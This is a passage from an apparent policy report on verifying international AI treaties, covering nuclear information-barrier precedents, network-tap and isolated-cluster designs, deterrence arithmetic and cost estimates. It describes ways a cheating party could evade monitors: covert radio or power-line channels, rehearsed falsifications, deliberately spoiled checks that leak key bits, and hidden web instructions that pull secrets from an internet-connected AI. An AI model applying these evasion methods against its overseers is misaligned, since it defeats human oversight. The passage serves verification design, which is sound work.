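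This work produced a system called AVNG, which checked whether a container held any plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below a set limit, and whether the amount of plutonium was above a set threshold. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* ranks this method among the initiative's most important results.

Experts from all three parties took part in the initial design. The United States paid for the final system, and the Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF built and demonstrated it (Smith and MacArthur, *AVNG*, 2019). The system relied more on software to protect secrets than American systems had, and its equipment sat in something close to a room rather than in shielded boxes.

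The best account of how the two sides got on is *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* by Luke (2010), who worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory. In the early years, the experts met twice a year, held monthly conference calls and emailed each other freely. Russia's information barrier turned out much like earlier American ones, which Luke attributes to both countries hiding the same information. The project took too long, partly because staff left and others had to learn the work. Luke also blames budgets and politicians for the delays.

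The Americans could discuss the design in detail, but they couldn't see the raw measurements that the barrier hid. To check that the machine gave accurate results, they insisted on joint measurements of plutonium samples with known properties. Luke calls this a less than ideal solution that gave the inspecting side some confidence. These measurements would reveal a badly calibrated detector but not a hidden switch that changed the result only when a real weapon component was inside, because the Russian side would know when it was measuring a test sample.

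Luke concludes that adversaries can design an instrument together, though it takes a great deal of work. MacArthur and colleagues, however, say the AVNG project explored some of the issues of joint development but was not a true example of it. Their criticism matters for an AI treaty because AVNG didn't follow the procedure they recommend. One country built the machine, and there is no sign that the other ever took home a randomly chosen copy to dismantle.

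Britain and Norway came closer to building a device together. In 2007 they began work on a small, battery-powered information barrier made from standard electronic parts. Norway has no nuclear weapons and must not learn how to make them, so the team started with cobalt-60, a radioactive substitute that let them discuss the design freely, according to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*. In autumn 2012 they tested the device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. They then improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised samples, as the two countries report in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015).

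The team wrote the same calculation in two programming languages, Ada and assembly, to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. Ada is fairly easy to read, but it needs a compiler to turn it into machine code, and a compromised compiler could add something that isn't in the source. Assembly is tedious to read but corresponds closely to what the processor does.

Norway and the United Kingdom still describe the result as a research tool and expect it to be difficult to use in a real inspection. Both sides need slow, elaborate procedures to accept that equipment is authentic and then to guard it. In a December 2010 exercise at a British nuclear weapons site, Norwegians played inspectors from a fictional country. For security reasons, their hosts wouldn't explain how the containers were made or provide plans of the building, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether the seals would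 hold or whether the host could fool a radiation detector. An AI Verifier could have the same trouble even with a network tap that worked as designed, if the Prover refused to show which cables bypassed it.

Later designers have tried to divide the device itself. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes one part that handles the secret measurements and another that communicates with the user. The host supplies the hardware for the secret part, and the firmware comes from a separate source. This would make it harder to plant a backdoor that needs both, although one in the hardware alone might still work.

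These projects show that engineers from two governments can agree on a barrier and make it work in a laboratory. They are weaker evidence of how a barrier would fare against a determined cheat, because Britain and Norway are allies, and the United States and Russia were on unusually good terms when their work began. Monitoring AI chips would also be much harder. Each nuclear instrument measured a stationary container and gave a few yes-or-no answers, whereas a monitor in a data centre would have to follow enormous amounts of changing traffic around the clock.

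### How simple can the device be?

The best reply to these difficulties is that the shared device can be much simpler than an AI accelerator. Harack and colleagues say that people can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features than today's. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser at Princeton built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. It has a few thousand transistors, and its makers could hardly have planned a backdoor for an arms inspection decades later. A state could still substitute a modern counterfeit, but inspectors with a microscope would have a good chance of spotting it.

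Using less software also helps. The Linux operating system contains millions of lines of code, and researchers have found over 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. Baker and colleagues note that some open hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines, and that a system made just for verification could leave out most of what a general-purpose one needs. Simplicity doesn't guarantee security, though. One hardware security expert told them that researchers had broken every hardware security module they had been able to examine. This is only one expert's view, and it seems to conflict with the fact that nobody has publicly broken a few top-rated modules, but those modules may just have had fewer attackers.

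The speed the device needs limits how simple it can be. A 1975 processor is far too slow to encrypt a data centre's traffic or recheck an AI chip's work, as a flexHEG would have to. Harack and colleagues expect chips that inspectors can check after manufacture to be slower than the leading chips, and they expect the gap to be largest for AI processors and the networking between them. A guarantee processor that did everything its designers hope for might be too complicated to examine properly.

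The states could require the device to do less. Harack and colleagues suggest recording only what goes in and out of a large group of chips, and sending the Verifier a hash of each whole file instead of each packet. They cite other researchers' calculations that inference needs very little bandwidth to and from the group. In the running example, a secret training run on 5,000 GPUs would span about 70 racks of 72 GPUs, and the data exchanged between racks would have to pass the recorders. The recorders would not capture the work inside each rack. A Prover might also find a training method that needed so little communication between racks that it could hide the data among ordinary traffic.

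Luke's experience also favours a narrow task. He thinks a general measurement system is too large a problem for a joint team, and he credits AVNG's progress partly to its three fixed questions. A recorder that hashes files and signs the result is a narrower task than a flexHEG with rules that the states can update later, which is close to the general system he warns against. Harack and colleagues point out that work on the inspection equipment for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles started years before the two sides signed it. Luke would have each country work alone until it knows what an agreement will require, before starting on a joint design.

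Someone must still check whether a simple recorder's records match the Prover's declarations. That analysis requires much faster chips, and Baker and colleagues expect that scanning those chips and disclosing their designs will be harder than for the recorders. They would let the analysis run on separate chips in a building away from the data centre. The Verifier would supply and secure the machines there, and the Prover would control what leaves the building.

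## Can verification avoid relying on a shared trusted chip?

Rival states could probably check each other's AI work without a chip that both trust, but they would still need special monitoring devices and closely guarded buildings. Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that each side bring its own simple device. Both devices do the same calculation on the same data, and the two sides accept a result only if the devices agree. The Prover can let the Verifier's device into its data centre without trusting it, because the Prover sees and checks everything the device sends out.

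Cankaya published the 2026 system overview as a working draft so that experts could point out its mistakes. Nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya wants researchers to give much lower priority to processors that two rivals could both trust.

He also sets the demanding goal of recording enough to identify every forward pass, a single run of data through a model. Counting the operations used for training would not be enough to detect a Prover using an approved model for a banned purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. He expects that a system that can catch such misuse would also catch secret training.

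### One request, from the fibre to the verdict

In the running example, the Prover has declared that a pod only answers customers' questions. A pod is a group of up to a few hundred AI chips that work closely together. The model runs entirely inside it, so relatively little data has to cross the pod's boundary, and all of that data passes a network tap. One customer's question would go through Cankaya's system like this:

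1. The question arrives as light in an optical fibre. A passive splitter divides the light, so that the pod receives one copy and the tap another. The answer passes the tap on its way out. A separate device on the same connection, an active warden, cleans up the timing and headers of the data packets so that nobody can hide messages there.
2. The tap, which the Verifier trusts, hashes the traffic a few packets at a time. It doesn't know what the packets mean or where one message ends and the next begins. It sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry stolen information. Both sides note when each hash arrives.
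3. Another splitter shows every outgoing hash to both sides. The Prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap has sent nothing else.
4. The Prover stores the traffic, or keeps whatever it needs to reproduce it exactly. It also writes a manifest, a list that says which hashes belong to which question, answer or file.
5. Later, perhaps much later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random. It sends its choice over a one-way link into an isolated site inside the Prover's data centre.
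6. The Prover supplies the matching traffic and the details needed to repeat the work. At least three small clusters receive identical copies. The Prover trusts one cluster, the Verifier trusts another, and the last comes from a third party.
7. Each cluster hashes the traffic to confirm that the Prover hasn't changed it, puts the packets back together and runs the declared model on the question again. It then checks the rules, for instance whether the work was inference and whether the model was an approved one.
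8. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, the site releases a short answer in a fixed format. When there is no problem, this could be just the hashes that the Verifier asked about. Otherwise the answer could point to the hashes of the suspicious traffic.

The question, the answer and the model's weights never leave the data centre. If the stored traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, the Prover fails the check. If the re-run gives a different answer, both sides investigate. They also investigate if the clusters disagree, and in that case nothing leaves the site.

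The re-run has to match exactly, because a Prover could hide a message in any difference that the Verifier agreed to ignore. AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Cankaya argues that the Prover can make an exact match possible by recording the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. Only the last of these changes constantly while a service is running. He has reproduced the arithmetic of Qwen3 4B, a small model, with an emulator that doesn't need the original hardware. The emulator is a proof of concept that he hasn't optimised for speed.

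Re-running a large model quickly requires fast AI chips, which are too complicated for either side to inspect fully. Cankaya would pair each fast chip with a small, slow device that its owner trusts. The device sends the fast chip the inputs but not the Prover's declared answer, then compares the chip's answer with the declared one. A compromised chip therefore can't simply copy the declared answer. But the Prover also supplies the inputs, so a Prover with a backdoor in the Verifier's fast chips could hide the answer in the inputs for the chips to find. A Verifier that bought its chips from the Prover's companies would have to take this possibility seriously.

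### Glass instead of a shared chip

Cankaya says that both sides need to inspect only the analogue parts, which direct signals but have no digital logic. The simplest splitter is two or more glass fibres fused at the core, which an inspector can check with a microscope. A data diode is a link that carries data only one way. Its sending end can have a laser but no light sensor, and its receiving end a sensor but no laser. The Prover can also watch the link for light travelling in the wrong direction. If inspecting a part properly would destroy it, technicians can swap in a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

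Outgoing messages need more care, because the light that carries a hash could also carry secrets in small changes of wavelength or timing. The Prover sends each message through a gateway it controls, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back into light, and can release it at a random moment. The gateway could alter the hashes, so a splitter sends a copy of its output back to the Verifier's tap, which compares the copy with the original message.

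If the two differ, the tap has to warn the Verifier in a way that the Prover can't block or forge, and Cankaya lists such an alarm channel as an open problem. He suggests that taps could sign summaries of their hashes, which would expose any missing hashes. But a tap that signs summaries holds a secret key inside the Prover's building, so guards and inspections would have to protect that key, as with an enclave.

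The claim about analogue parts applies only to the equipment that both sides must inspect. Each side also needs digital devices that it trusts itself, and these are hard to obtain. Cankaya notes that security agencies need years and expensive facilities to secure the supply chain even for the processor that turns light into bits. He would reduce dependence on any one supplier by building each tap from several very simple devices with different origins, which works only if the devices don't share a flaw.

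The isolated site needs the strictest protection because Verifier-controlled computers handle the Prover's weights and customer data there. Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. The site might occupy only three server racks, so the states could guard it far more carefully than a whole data centre.

Even perfect containment would leave one leak. If the Verifier's cluster deliberately gives a wrong result, no disclosure comes out, and the Verifier learns one bit from its absence. The cluster could convey more by choosing which check to spoil. Spoiling one particular check out of 1,000 conveys about ten bits, so about 26 deliberate faults could reveal a 256-bit encryption key. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

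### Who runs the checking site?

Harack and colleagues also separate recording from checking, but they would do the checking in a data centre that both states verify and monitor, preferably in a neutral country. The Prover's own data centre would give the Verifier only hashes of its data. The jointly monitored centre would later check the Prover's real data against those hashes, run the Verifier's secret tests on the data, give both sides the result and erase the data.

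Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the hashes. The Prover's chips could do it with their confidential-computing features, or narrow-purpose devices in the network could record the traffic between pods. States could use both, so that a cheater would have to defeat two systems with separate keys. They also suggest that states unable to agree on one network device install two or more independently designed ones that hash the same traffic, with only the Prover's device keeping a readable copy. This arrangement is close to Cankaya's approach.

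However, the scheme still relies on a shared trusted chip in the neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues say confidential computing is optional in the Prover's data centre but strictly required in the neutral one, because the same machines there handle both sides' secrets. The attacks on commercial enclaves would still matter there, although a Prover could no longer carry them out unobserved in its own building. Cankaya avoids relying on a shared trusted chip by giving each side its own cluster.

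Nobody has publicly shown how to secure a neutral centre against leading states. Harack and colleagues admit this and expect the problem to be harder because both sides must verify the building. Disconnecting the centre from outside networks would help keep secrets in, but the monitoring equipment would then have no easy way to send reports. Each state might also demand the power to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the building.

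Baker and colleagues propose a separate checking site, which they call a trusted cluster. The Prover could shield the room against radio waves, watch what appears on the screens and make sure that the Verifier's operators don't take storage devices out. An operator could still take a bribe, but they point out that the Prover already accepts this risk with the staff of its own data centres.

| | Cankaya | Harack and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
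|---|---|---|---|
| What records the work? | Taps trusted by the Verifier, whose output the Prover checks | Confidential computing, network devices or both | Jointly vetted taps and analogue sensors |
| Where does the checking happen? | Isolated site in the Prover's data centre | Jointly monitored centre, preferably in a neutral country | Trusted cluster, in the data centre or elsewhere |
| What protects the Prover's secrets there? | Comparison of outputs, isolation and guards | Confidential computing, isolation and guards | The Prover's control of the room and its connections |
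| Must both sides trust a digital device? | No | Yes, at least in the neutral centre | Yes, for the recording devices |

Cankaya leaves open how many sites there should be. With a site in every data centre, sensitive data would never have to travel, but each site would be another place where the Verifier might steal something. With fewer sites, the Prover would have to send encrypted copies of its secrets to another building.

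### When imperfect devices are enough

Cankaya argues that these designs can work even though all of them would have flaws. He borrows the term "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell for an attacker that cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. The earlier condition for deterrence, p × C > G (the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain), applies to such an attacker. It has to succeed on every attempt because, unlike an attacker that doesn't mind getting caught, it can't keep trying until something works.

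In Gloria Z's data centre, a hidden training run on 1% of the capacity took 116 days to reach the banned size. Suppose the Prover has to falsify one record on each of those days, and the Verifier's devices have a 1% chance of catching each falsification. The chance that they miss all of them is 0.99¹¹⁶, or about 31%, so the Verifier would have about a 69% chance of exposing the run.

Secret rehearsal undermines this. If practice makes each falsification 99.99% reliable, the whole run has about a 99% chance of staying hidden. Repetition helps the Verifier only against unreliable attacks, and a software flaw that fools a device once may well fool it the same way every time until someone finds the flaw.

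Cankaya replies that the attacker would have to beat every layer of protection at once, using flaws that public testing had missed. But a government with a full copy of the system could rehearse against all the layers together, though not against the Verifier's random choices or software that nobody has written yet. While the Prover's records exist, the Verifier can check them again with better programs, so a cheater has to guess what those programs will find. The Verifier could also keep the design of its own devices secret, since the Prover doesn't have to trust them. That would make the devices harder to copy, but outsiders could no longer look for flaws in them.

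Faults that look like cheating weaken the other side of the inequality. If the Verifier can prove deliberate cheating in only a fraction a of the cases it detects, and the Prover pays nothing for the rest, the condition becomes

p × a × C > G.

If p is 95% and the Verifier can prove every case, the loss from getting caught has to be about 1.05 times the gain. If the Verifier can prove only one case in ten, the loss has to be about 10.5 times the gain. Better detection alone can't make up for this, because p is already close to its maximum.

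A trial period would help both sides learn how often the equipment fails when nobody is cheating. If it fails one check in 10,000 and the site does 10,000 checks a day, there would be about 30 failures a month. A Prover that falsified another 0.01% of its records would raise the number to about 60, far too many to explain by chance. But the Prover could cause faults on purpose during the trial so that 60 a month looked normal.

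The third party's cluster can also help settle disputes. Cankaya allows a result out only if the clusters agree, so a guilty Prover could prevent a verdict by making its own cluster disagree. With only two clusters, nobody could tell which was wrong. A third would show which one differs from the others, provided that both sides accept its owner as neutral.

Cankaya says the states need to agree on a series of steps, each revealing more, that reliably ends by establishing either a fault or bad faith, but he doesn't design one. Harack and colleagues suggest human assessors as a last resort. The assessors would examine the disputed data inside the neutral centre and send out one bit for each judgement. Because they would remember what they saw, they might be barred from working for governments or leading AI companies for some years afterwards. In the most extreme version, they would live in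 isolation for years.

### What a tap can't see

Taps and sensors monitor a chip only "from the outside", as Baker and colleagues put it, so the Verifier has to infer what the chip was doing and could make mistakes or be tricked.

The tap in the example does not record traffic that stays inside the pod. Cankaya leaves the connections between chips untapped by default because they carry far more data, most of it intermediate results that mean little by themselves. This arrangement suits inference. To monitor declared training, the states would need either a boundary around a much larger group of chips, perhaps the whole cluster, or taps that record random samples of traffic on the fast internal connections.

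A pod is large enough to matter under a strict treaty. At the per-chip speed Gloria Z assumes, 300 chips perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold mentioned earlier, in about 39 days. None of the traffic between them would cross the tap. The running example is easier because RAND's definition of a large run requires thousands of chips, which would have to exchange data between pods.

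The Prover would still have to get training data into the pod and the finished model out. The tap would record both transfers, and the Prover would have to explain them. To avoid this, it might smuggle data past the tap by radio or through the power lines. Shielding, filters and deliberate radio noise could limit such hidden channels, and Cankaya thinks it much more realistic to hold them below a few thousand bits a second than to eliminate them.

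That limit would stop some kinds of cheating but not others. At 1,000 bits a second, smuggling out a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry roughly 60 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so the Prover could leave the secret model in the pod and smuggle out only its answers. Cankaya lists as an open question how much useful work a cheat could do through such a narrow channel.

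The Verifier could try to erase a hidden model by making the Prover fill the pod's entire memory with random data. It would then request random pieces of that data and time the replies. A server can read its own memory in about 70 to 200 billionths of a second, whereas fetching data from another server takes one or two millionths. A late reply would suggest that the data was stored elsewhere and something else was occupying the memory. Wiping a pod's working memory this way would take tens of minutes, and wiping its solid-state drives would take hours. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

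Analogue sensors offer a separate check on the total amount of work. Baker and colleagues would look for three signs of a large undeclared job: declared work that runs suspiciously slowly, chips that use more power than that work requires, and physical signals that don't match it. The Verifier has to know how fast and how efficiently an honest Prover would run the same job, and they list that modelling among the unsolved problems.

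Small errors in such estimates add up quickly. If the Verifier could estimate the work done in Gloria Z's data centre only to within 5%, a Prover could hide 5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and reach the strict threshold in about 23 days. The 5% is only an illustration, because nobody knows how accurate the estimates would be if a Prover tried to deceive the sensors.

Harack and colleagues say that detailed power readings from inside a data centre can't yet reliably show what kind of work is running, even when the Prover isn't trying to deceive anyone. Cankaya cites a more encouraging demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, in which an AI system distinguished training from inference using power, temperature, memory use and other readings. But a Prover could falsify any readings that came from the chips. It would also have good reason to refuse very precise sensors, because an attacker who measures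 a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data even when confidential computing is on.

A Prover might construct fake records of training that never happened and still pass a partial re-run of the declared work. Baker and colleagues want further tests to catch such fakes. AI systems that use the internet are even harder to verify. Harack and colleagues warn that an outside website could send hidden instructions to such a system and receive secrets from it, and they think this may have no solution. A tap would record the exchange, but the Verifier couldn't always tell an ordinary web page from a coded message.

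### What the states would still have to build and guard

Without a shared chip, rivals don't have to design a complicated processor together and then prove that every copy is clean, but verification still needs purpose-built hardware. Cankaya's tap is a dedicated verification device, though it should be much simpler than a flexHEG's guarantee processor because it has one fixed job and no software.

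Many of the parts exist in some form. Stock exchanges already tap and record their network traffic, and Deutsche Börse uses 60 specialised devices for this in Frankfurt. Researchers at Princeton needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code to prototype a small device that checks a processor's work before releasing the output. Researchers at Rice University built a fast active warden from a programmable network switch. For a treaty, Cankaya would want a warden with its logic wired into an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, but nobody has built such a warden. The small devices that supervise the fast chips may also need custom FPGAs.

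Amodo Design, an engineering company, is testing whether passive splitters work at the speeds of the fastest data-centre connections. Cankaya also asks how to install the taps securely and how to power them, because a power cable is another route through which secrets could leak.

The guards are as important as the devices. They have to track everyone who enters the data centre and what they touch, watch the cables and the outer perimeter, and check for suspicious radio signals and sound. If the Prover could run one extra fibre past the tap, agreement between the two sides' devices would show only that both had recorded the same incomplete traffic. Cankaya's system therefore replaces much of the problem of trusting a chip with the problem of trusting a building. Inspectors know much more about checking buildings than chips, but the building would still belong to the Prover.

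Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the isolated site, so that no computer controlled by the Verifier would handle the Prover's secrets. The proofs are slow to produce, but random checks require few of them. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya calculates that 100 such chips could check a fleet of 200,000 chips by producing about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof passed, the Verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's inference was non-compliant. For a model 100 times larger, each proof would take about ten times as long if the trend in zkLLM's results continues.

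These proofs work with whole numbers and don't yet reproduce the rounding of AI chips, so they can't confirm an exact match with the recorded traffic. Even if researchers solve the rounding problem, the states would still need taps and guards, because a proof that the Prover did the declared work correctly doesn't show that its chips did nothing else.

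## What does each option cost in time, money and performance?

Using the enclaves on chips that states already own would be the quickest and cheapest option, and replacing every installed chip would be by far the most expensive. Retrofitted devices might take two to five years and cost a few per cent as much as the hardware they monitor. Building stronger security into new chips might add little to their price, but most chips probably wouldn't have it until the 2030s. Nearly all of these figures are expert guesses. The main exception is the slowdown from enclaves, which NVIDIA has measured for inference.

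Many of the time estimates come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, November 2024). For chips with built-in mechanisms, Ansari relies on *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), which estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the mechanisms and that the new chips would take another 4 years to spread widely enough.

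| | Enclaves on installed chips | Retrofitted modules or taps | New chips with built-in features | Replacing the installed fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first use | Now for companies; 1–4 years for a treaty, in Scher and Thiergart's judgement | 2–5 years for the main flexHEG design, but under 2 to design and test one variant, in Scher and Thiergart's judgement | 1.5–4 years, in the judgement of Aarne, Fist and Withers | No sooner than the new chips |
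| Time to wide coverage | No estimate; depends on which chips support them | No estimate; depends on how fast crews can install them | 5.5–8 years, in the judgement of Aarne, Fist and Withers; 3.7–7.9 in Petrie and Aarne's | No estimate; depends on factory output |
| Cost | Little new equipment, some lost output | Cankaya's target: below 10% of the hardware's cost, ideally below 1% | Under 1% of the chip's area for one design, as Ansari reports | $120 billion for 4 million chips, by Baker and colleagues' calculation |
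| Slowdown | 1.0–7.5% for inference, by NVIDIA's measurement | No measurement | No measurement | As for new chips |
| Repair after installation | Most firmware, but not silicon | Most firmware; swap the device if the hardware is at fault | Most firmware, but not silicon | As for new chips |

### Where the dates come from

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of their estimates. They assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the September 2001 attacks, and that finding thousands of people to do the work is easy. They call these "very optimistic assumptions". Without a crisis of that size, the actual figures would probably be higher.

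Scher and Thiergart's estimate for enclaves is partly out of date. It includes the work of making NVIDIA's confidential computing run across several chips, which NVIDIA has since done. The harder task is making enclaves withstand attacks by a state, which Scher and Thiergart think could require new chips. If it does, the option in the table's first column becomes the option in the third.

Simple firmware updates to existing chips could provide basic workload attestation within months, but without strong security, according to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a blog post that discusses the forecast by Aarne, Fist and Withers.

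Petrie and Aarne expect retrofits to take two to four years to deploy if the devices are easy to fit to modern hardware, but they call that the main uncertainty. If fitting them proves difficult, states would have to wait for chip designers to build the feature in, which would put the retrofit on the slower timetable. Even a successful design would need help from the companies that run the data centres, especially if it replaced the network cards.

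Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. Two to four years from the date of their report is April 2027 to April 2029. No one has publicly shown a complete device yet, so the early end of that range looks unachievable.

A more limited retrofit might be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the flow of data in and out of small groups of perhaps 128 chips. Chips within a group could still exchange data quickly and answer text questions from outside, but connections between groups would be too slow for efficient large-scale training. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing equipment, along with physical access and monitoring. Better methods for training over slow connections would make the restriction less effective.

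The longest estimates are for built-in features. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to change all the leading chip designs. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years because, judging by NVIDIA's sales, older chips would remain useful for frontier development for that long after a new generation appears. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a chipmaker starts work. If work started in October 2026, that period would end between mid-2030 and late 2034.

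The second part of that sum, 2.7 to 3.9 years, may now be too long. Petrie and Aarne assumed that the computing power of NVIDIA's installed chips grows by 2.3 times a year. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that global capacity has grown by 3.3 times a year since 2022. If older chips lose importance in proportion to that faster growth, the second part shrinks to roughly 1.9 to 2.7 years and the total to 2.9 to 6.7 years. This assumes that every maker adopts the feature at once.

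The estimates are less independent than they look. Aarne helped write both forecasts for built-in chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an earlier flexHEG memo by Petrie and others, and thank Petrie for discussions or feedback. Agreement among these sources mostly shows that a small group of specialists shares the same expectations. A chip company's engineering schedule would be better evidence, but NVIDIA doesn't publish one.

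### Development is the cheap part

Petrie and Aarne put the cost of developing a working flexHEG outside the chip companies at $10 million to $100 million. They divide the work into four projects:

| Project | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 person-years |
| Accurate record of the chip's operations | About 24 person-years |
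| Automatic checking of the rules | 4 person-years for basic rules, at least 10 more for complex ones |

The projects total about 42 person-years for a basic version and 92 or more for an ambitious one, not counting the work of combining the parts. Teams could do much of this work in parallel, but each project depends partly on the one before it, so extra money would shorten the schedule only up to a point.

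IFP, a policy think tank, proposes a three-year public programme, costing about $30 million, to build a prototype that works in realistic conditions. Industry would then have to turn the prototype into a product. The $30 million doesn't cover manufacturing or installation. The proposal comes from someone who co-wrote the flexHEG reports, so the cost is an advocate's estimate.

Even $100 million for research is small compared with the price of the chips. It would buy about 3,300 accelerators at $30,000 each, fewer than the 5,000 in the running example of a secret training run. Research costs are therefore unlikely to decide which option states choose. The cost of equipping each data centre matters much more, and so does the time required.

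### What the installed fleet would cost

Baker and colleagues illustrate the cost of replacement with 4 million chips at $30,000 each, or $120 billion. The 4 million comes from an estimate of NVIDIA's data-centre GPU shipments in 2023, so it covers only part of the world's AI chips, and the fleet has grown a great deal since.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives newer figures in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. It estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one NVIDIA H100. A faster chip counts as more than one, so fewer than 16 million H100-class or better chips were running.

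This makes the price uncertain too. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the newer B300 now accounts for most of NVIDIA's AI chip revenue, and the H100 for less than a tenth. Newer chips usually deliver more computing power for the money, so the table uses $30,000 per H100-equivalent as a high price and assumes $15,000 as a low one. The last row extends Epoch AI's estimate by nine months at Emberson's growth rate.

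| Fleet | Assumed price per unit | Replacement | Retrofit at 1% | Retrofit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million GPUs, shipped in 2023 | $30,000 | $120 billion | $1.2 billion | $12 billion |
| 16 million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | $15,000 | $240 billion | $2.4 billion | $24 billion |
| 16 million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | $30,000 | $480 billion | $4.8 billion | $48 billion |
| 39 million H100-equivalents, projected for September 2026 | $15,000 | $585 billion | $5.9 billion | $59 billion |

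Replacement costs 10 to 100 times as much as a retrofit in every row, but only because the calculation assumes that a retrofit costs 1% to 10% of the hardware. Cankaya set those percentages as a target because he expects governments and companies to reject anything more expensive. Nobody has yet built the system and measured its actual cost. Petrie and Aarne make a similar rough guess that AI developers would tolerate an extra 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with high-level support.

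At 1% of the price of a $30,000 chip, the budget is $300 per chip. That comes to $2,400 for a server with eight GPUs, or $90,000 for a pod of 300 chips behind one set of network taps. At 10%, the server's budget is $24,000 and the pod's is $900,000. A guarantee processor, enclosure, sensors and battery would be hard to fit within $2,400. Taps are easier to fit within the budget because many chips can share them.

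Guards could use up the budget as well. Keeping one guard post staffed day and night takes about five people. If each costs $100,000 a year, the post costs $2.5 million over five years. The 10,000 chips in Gloria Z's data centre would cost $300 million at the high price, so one guard post would take most of a 1% budget of $3 million. A 10% budget could pay for several posts and the equipment, and a larger data centre could spread the cost over more chips.

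States could save money by covering fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Replacing only those would cost at most $60 billion to $120 billion. But about 12 million elsewhere would not be replaced, and a government that wanted to cheat would use those.

### Slower chips are also a cost

Enclaves on installed chips need little new equipment, but they reduce the chips' output, by an average of 3.9% in NVIDIA's test. Across the whole fleet, that loss would equal the output of chips worth about $9 billion to $19 billion at the two prices for the end of 2025. A retrofit that cost 4% of the hardware's price and didn't slow the chips would be about as expensive. The comparison is rough because the test covered only inference on one server, and many customers may want confidential computing anyway.

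A passive network tap should hardly slow the chips, since it copies light already travelling along the fibre. An interlock, which all traffic has to pass through, might slow them noticeably. Ansari calls its effect on performance an open question that published research has not addressed. Petrie and Aarne calculated how much computing power encryption needs, but their figures don't show how much slower a real training job would run.

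For built-in features, Ansari describes a design by Petrie that spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Each block tracks a usage allowance and can stop part of the chip when the allowance runs out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all 10,000 need fewer than 400 million, about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. That figure is encouraging for manufacturing cost, but we can infer little from it about speed. It also excludes the enclosure and the cost of testing a new chip design.

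### Why the cheapest option can become expensive

The cheapest option can become the most expensive if the silicon has a flaw, because the states may have to replace the AI chips themselves. If the flaw is in a separate module, they can replace just the module.

The chance of a serious flaw therefore belongs in the price. Suppose that replacing the fleet costs R and fitting modules costs a share r of that. Suppose also that enclaves cost nothing to switch on, and that enclaves and modules have the same chance q of an unfixable flaw. The expected cost is then qR for enclaves, and rR + qrR for modules, because a flaw means buying the modules twice. Modules are cheaper when

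q > r / (1 − r).

If modules cost 1% as much as the fleet, they are cheaper once the chance of an unfixable flaw exceeds about 1%. If they cost 10% as much, that threshold rises to about 11%. Given how many flaws researchers have found in commercial enclaves, an 11% chance of an unfixable one over the life of a treaty doesn't seem high.

This calculation overstates the cost of enclaves in one respect. States that discovered such a flaw could fit modules at that point instead of replacing the fleet, and so pay rR instead of R. But if nobody had developed the modules, the states would have to wait two to five years for them and couldn't rely on the enclaves' reports in the meantime. The main harm from the flaw would then be the lost years of verification.

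How easily a module can be swapped depends on where it is. Petrie and Aarne note that operators can already replace the management module in many servers without replacing the motherboard. Swapping something inside a sealed enclosure is harder, because somebody has to break the seal while both sides watch. A separate chip inside the accelerator's package would be about as hard to replace as the accelerator. Ease of repair therefore depends mainly on whether technicians can remove the device, and they might not be able to remove a purpose-built one.

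States would also need spare modules that both sides had already examined. If every module had the same flaw, the spares would not help, and a factory would have to make new ones.

If several governments must approve each software update, a government that was secretly exploiting a flaw could delay the patch. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures for minor changes, but an urgent security patch may not be minor. They also consider giving chip owners a minimum version of the rules that nobody could take away. But if that version had a security flaw, the other states couldn't fix it without the owner's cooperation.

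### What waiting would cost

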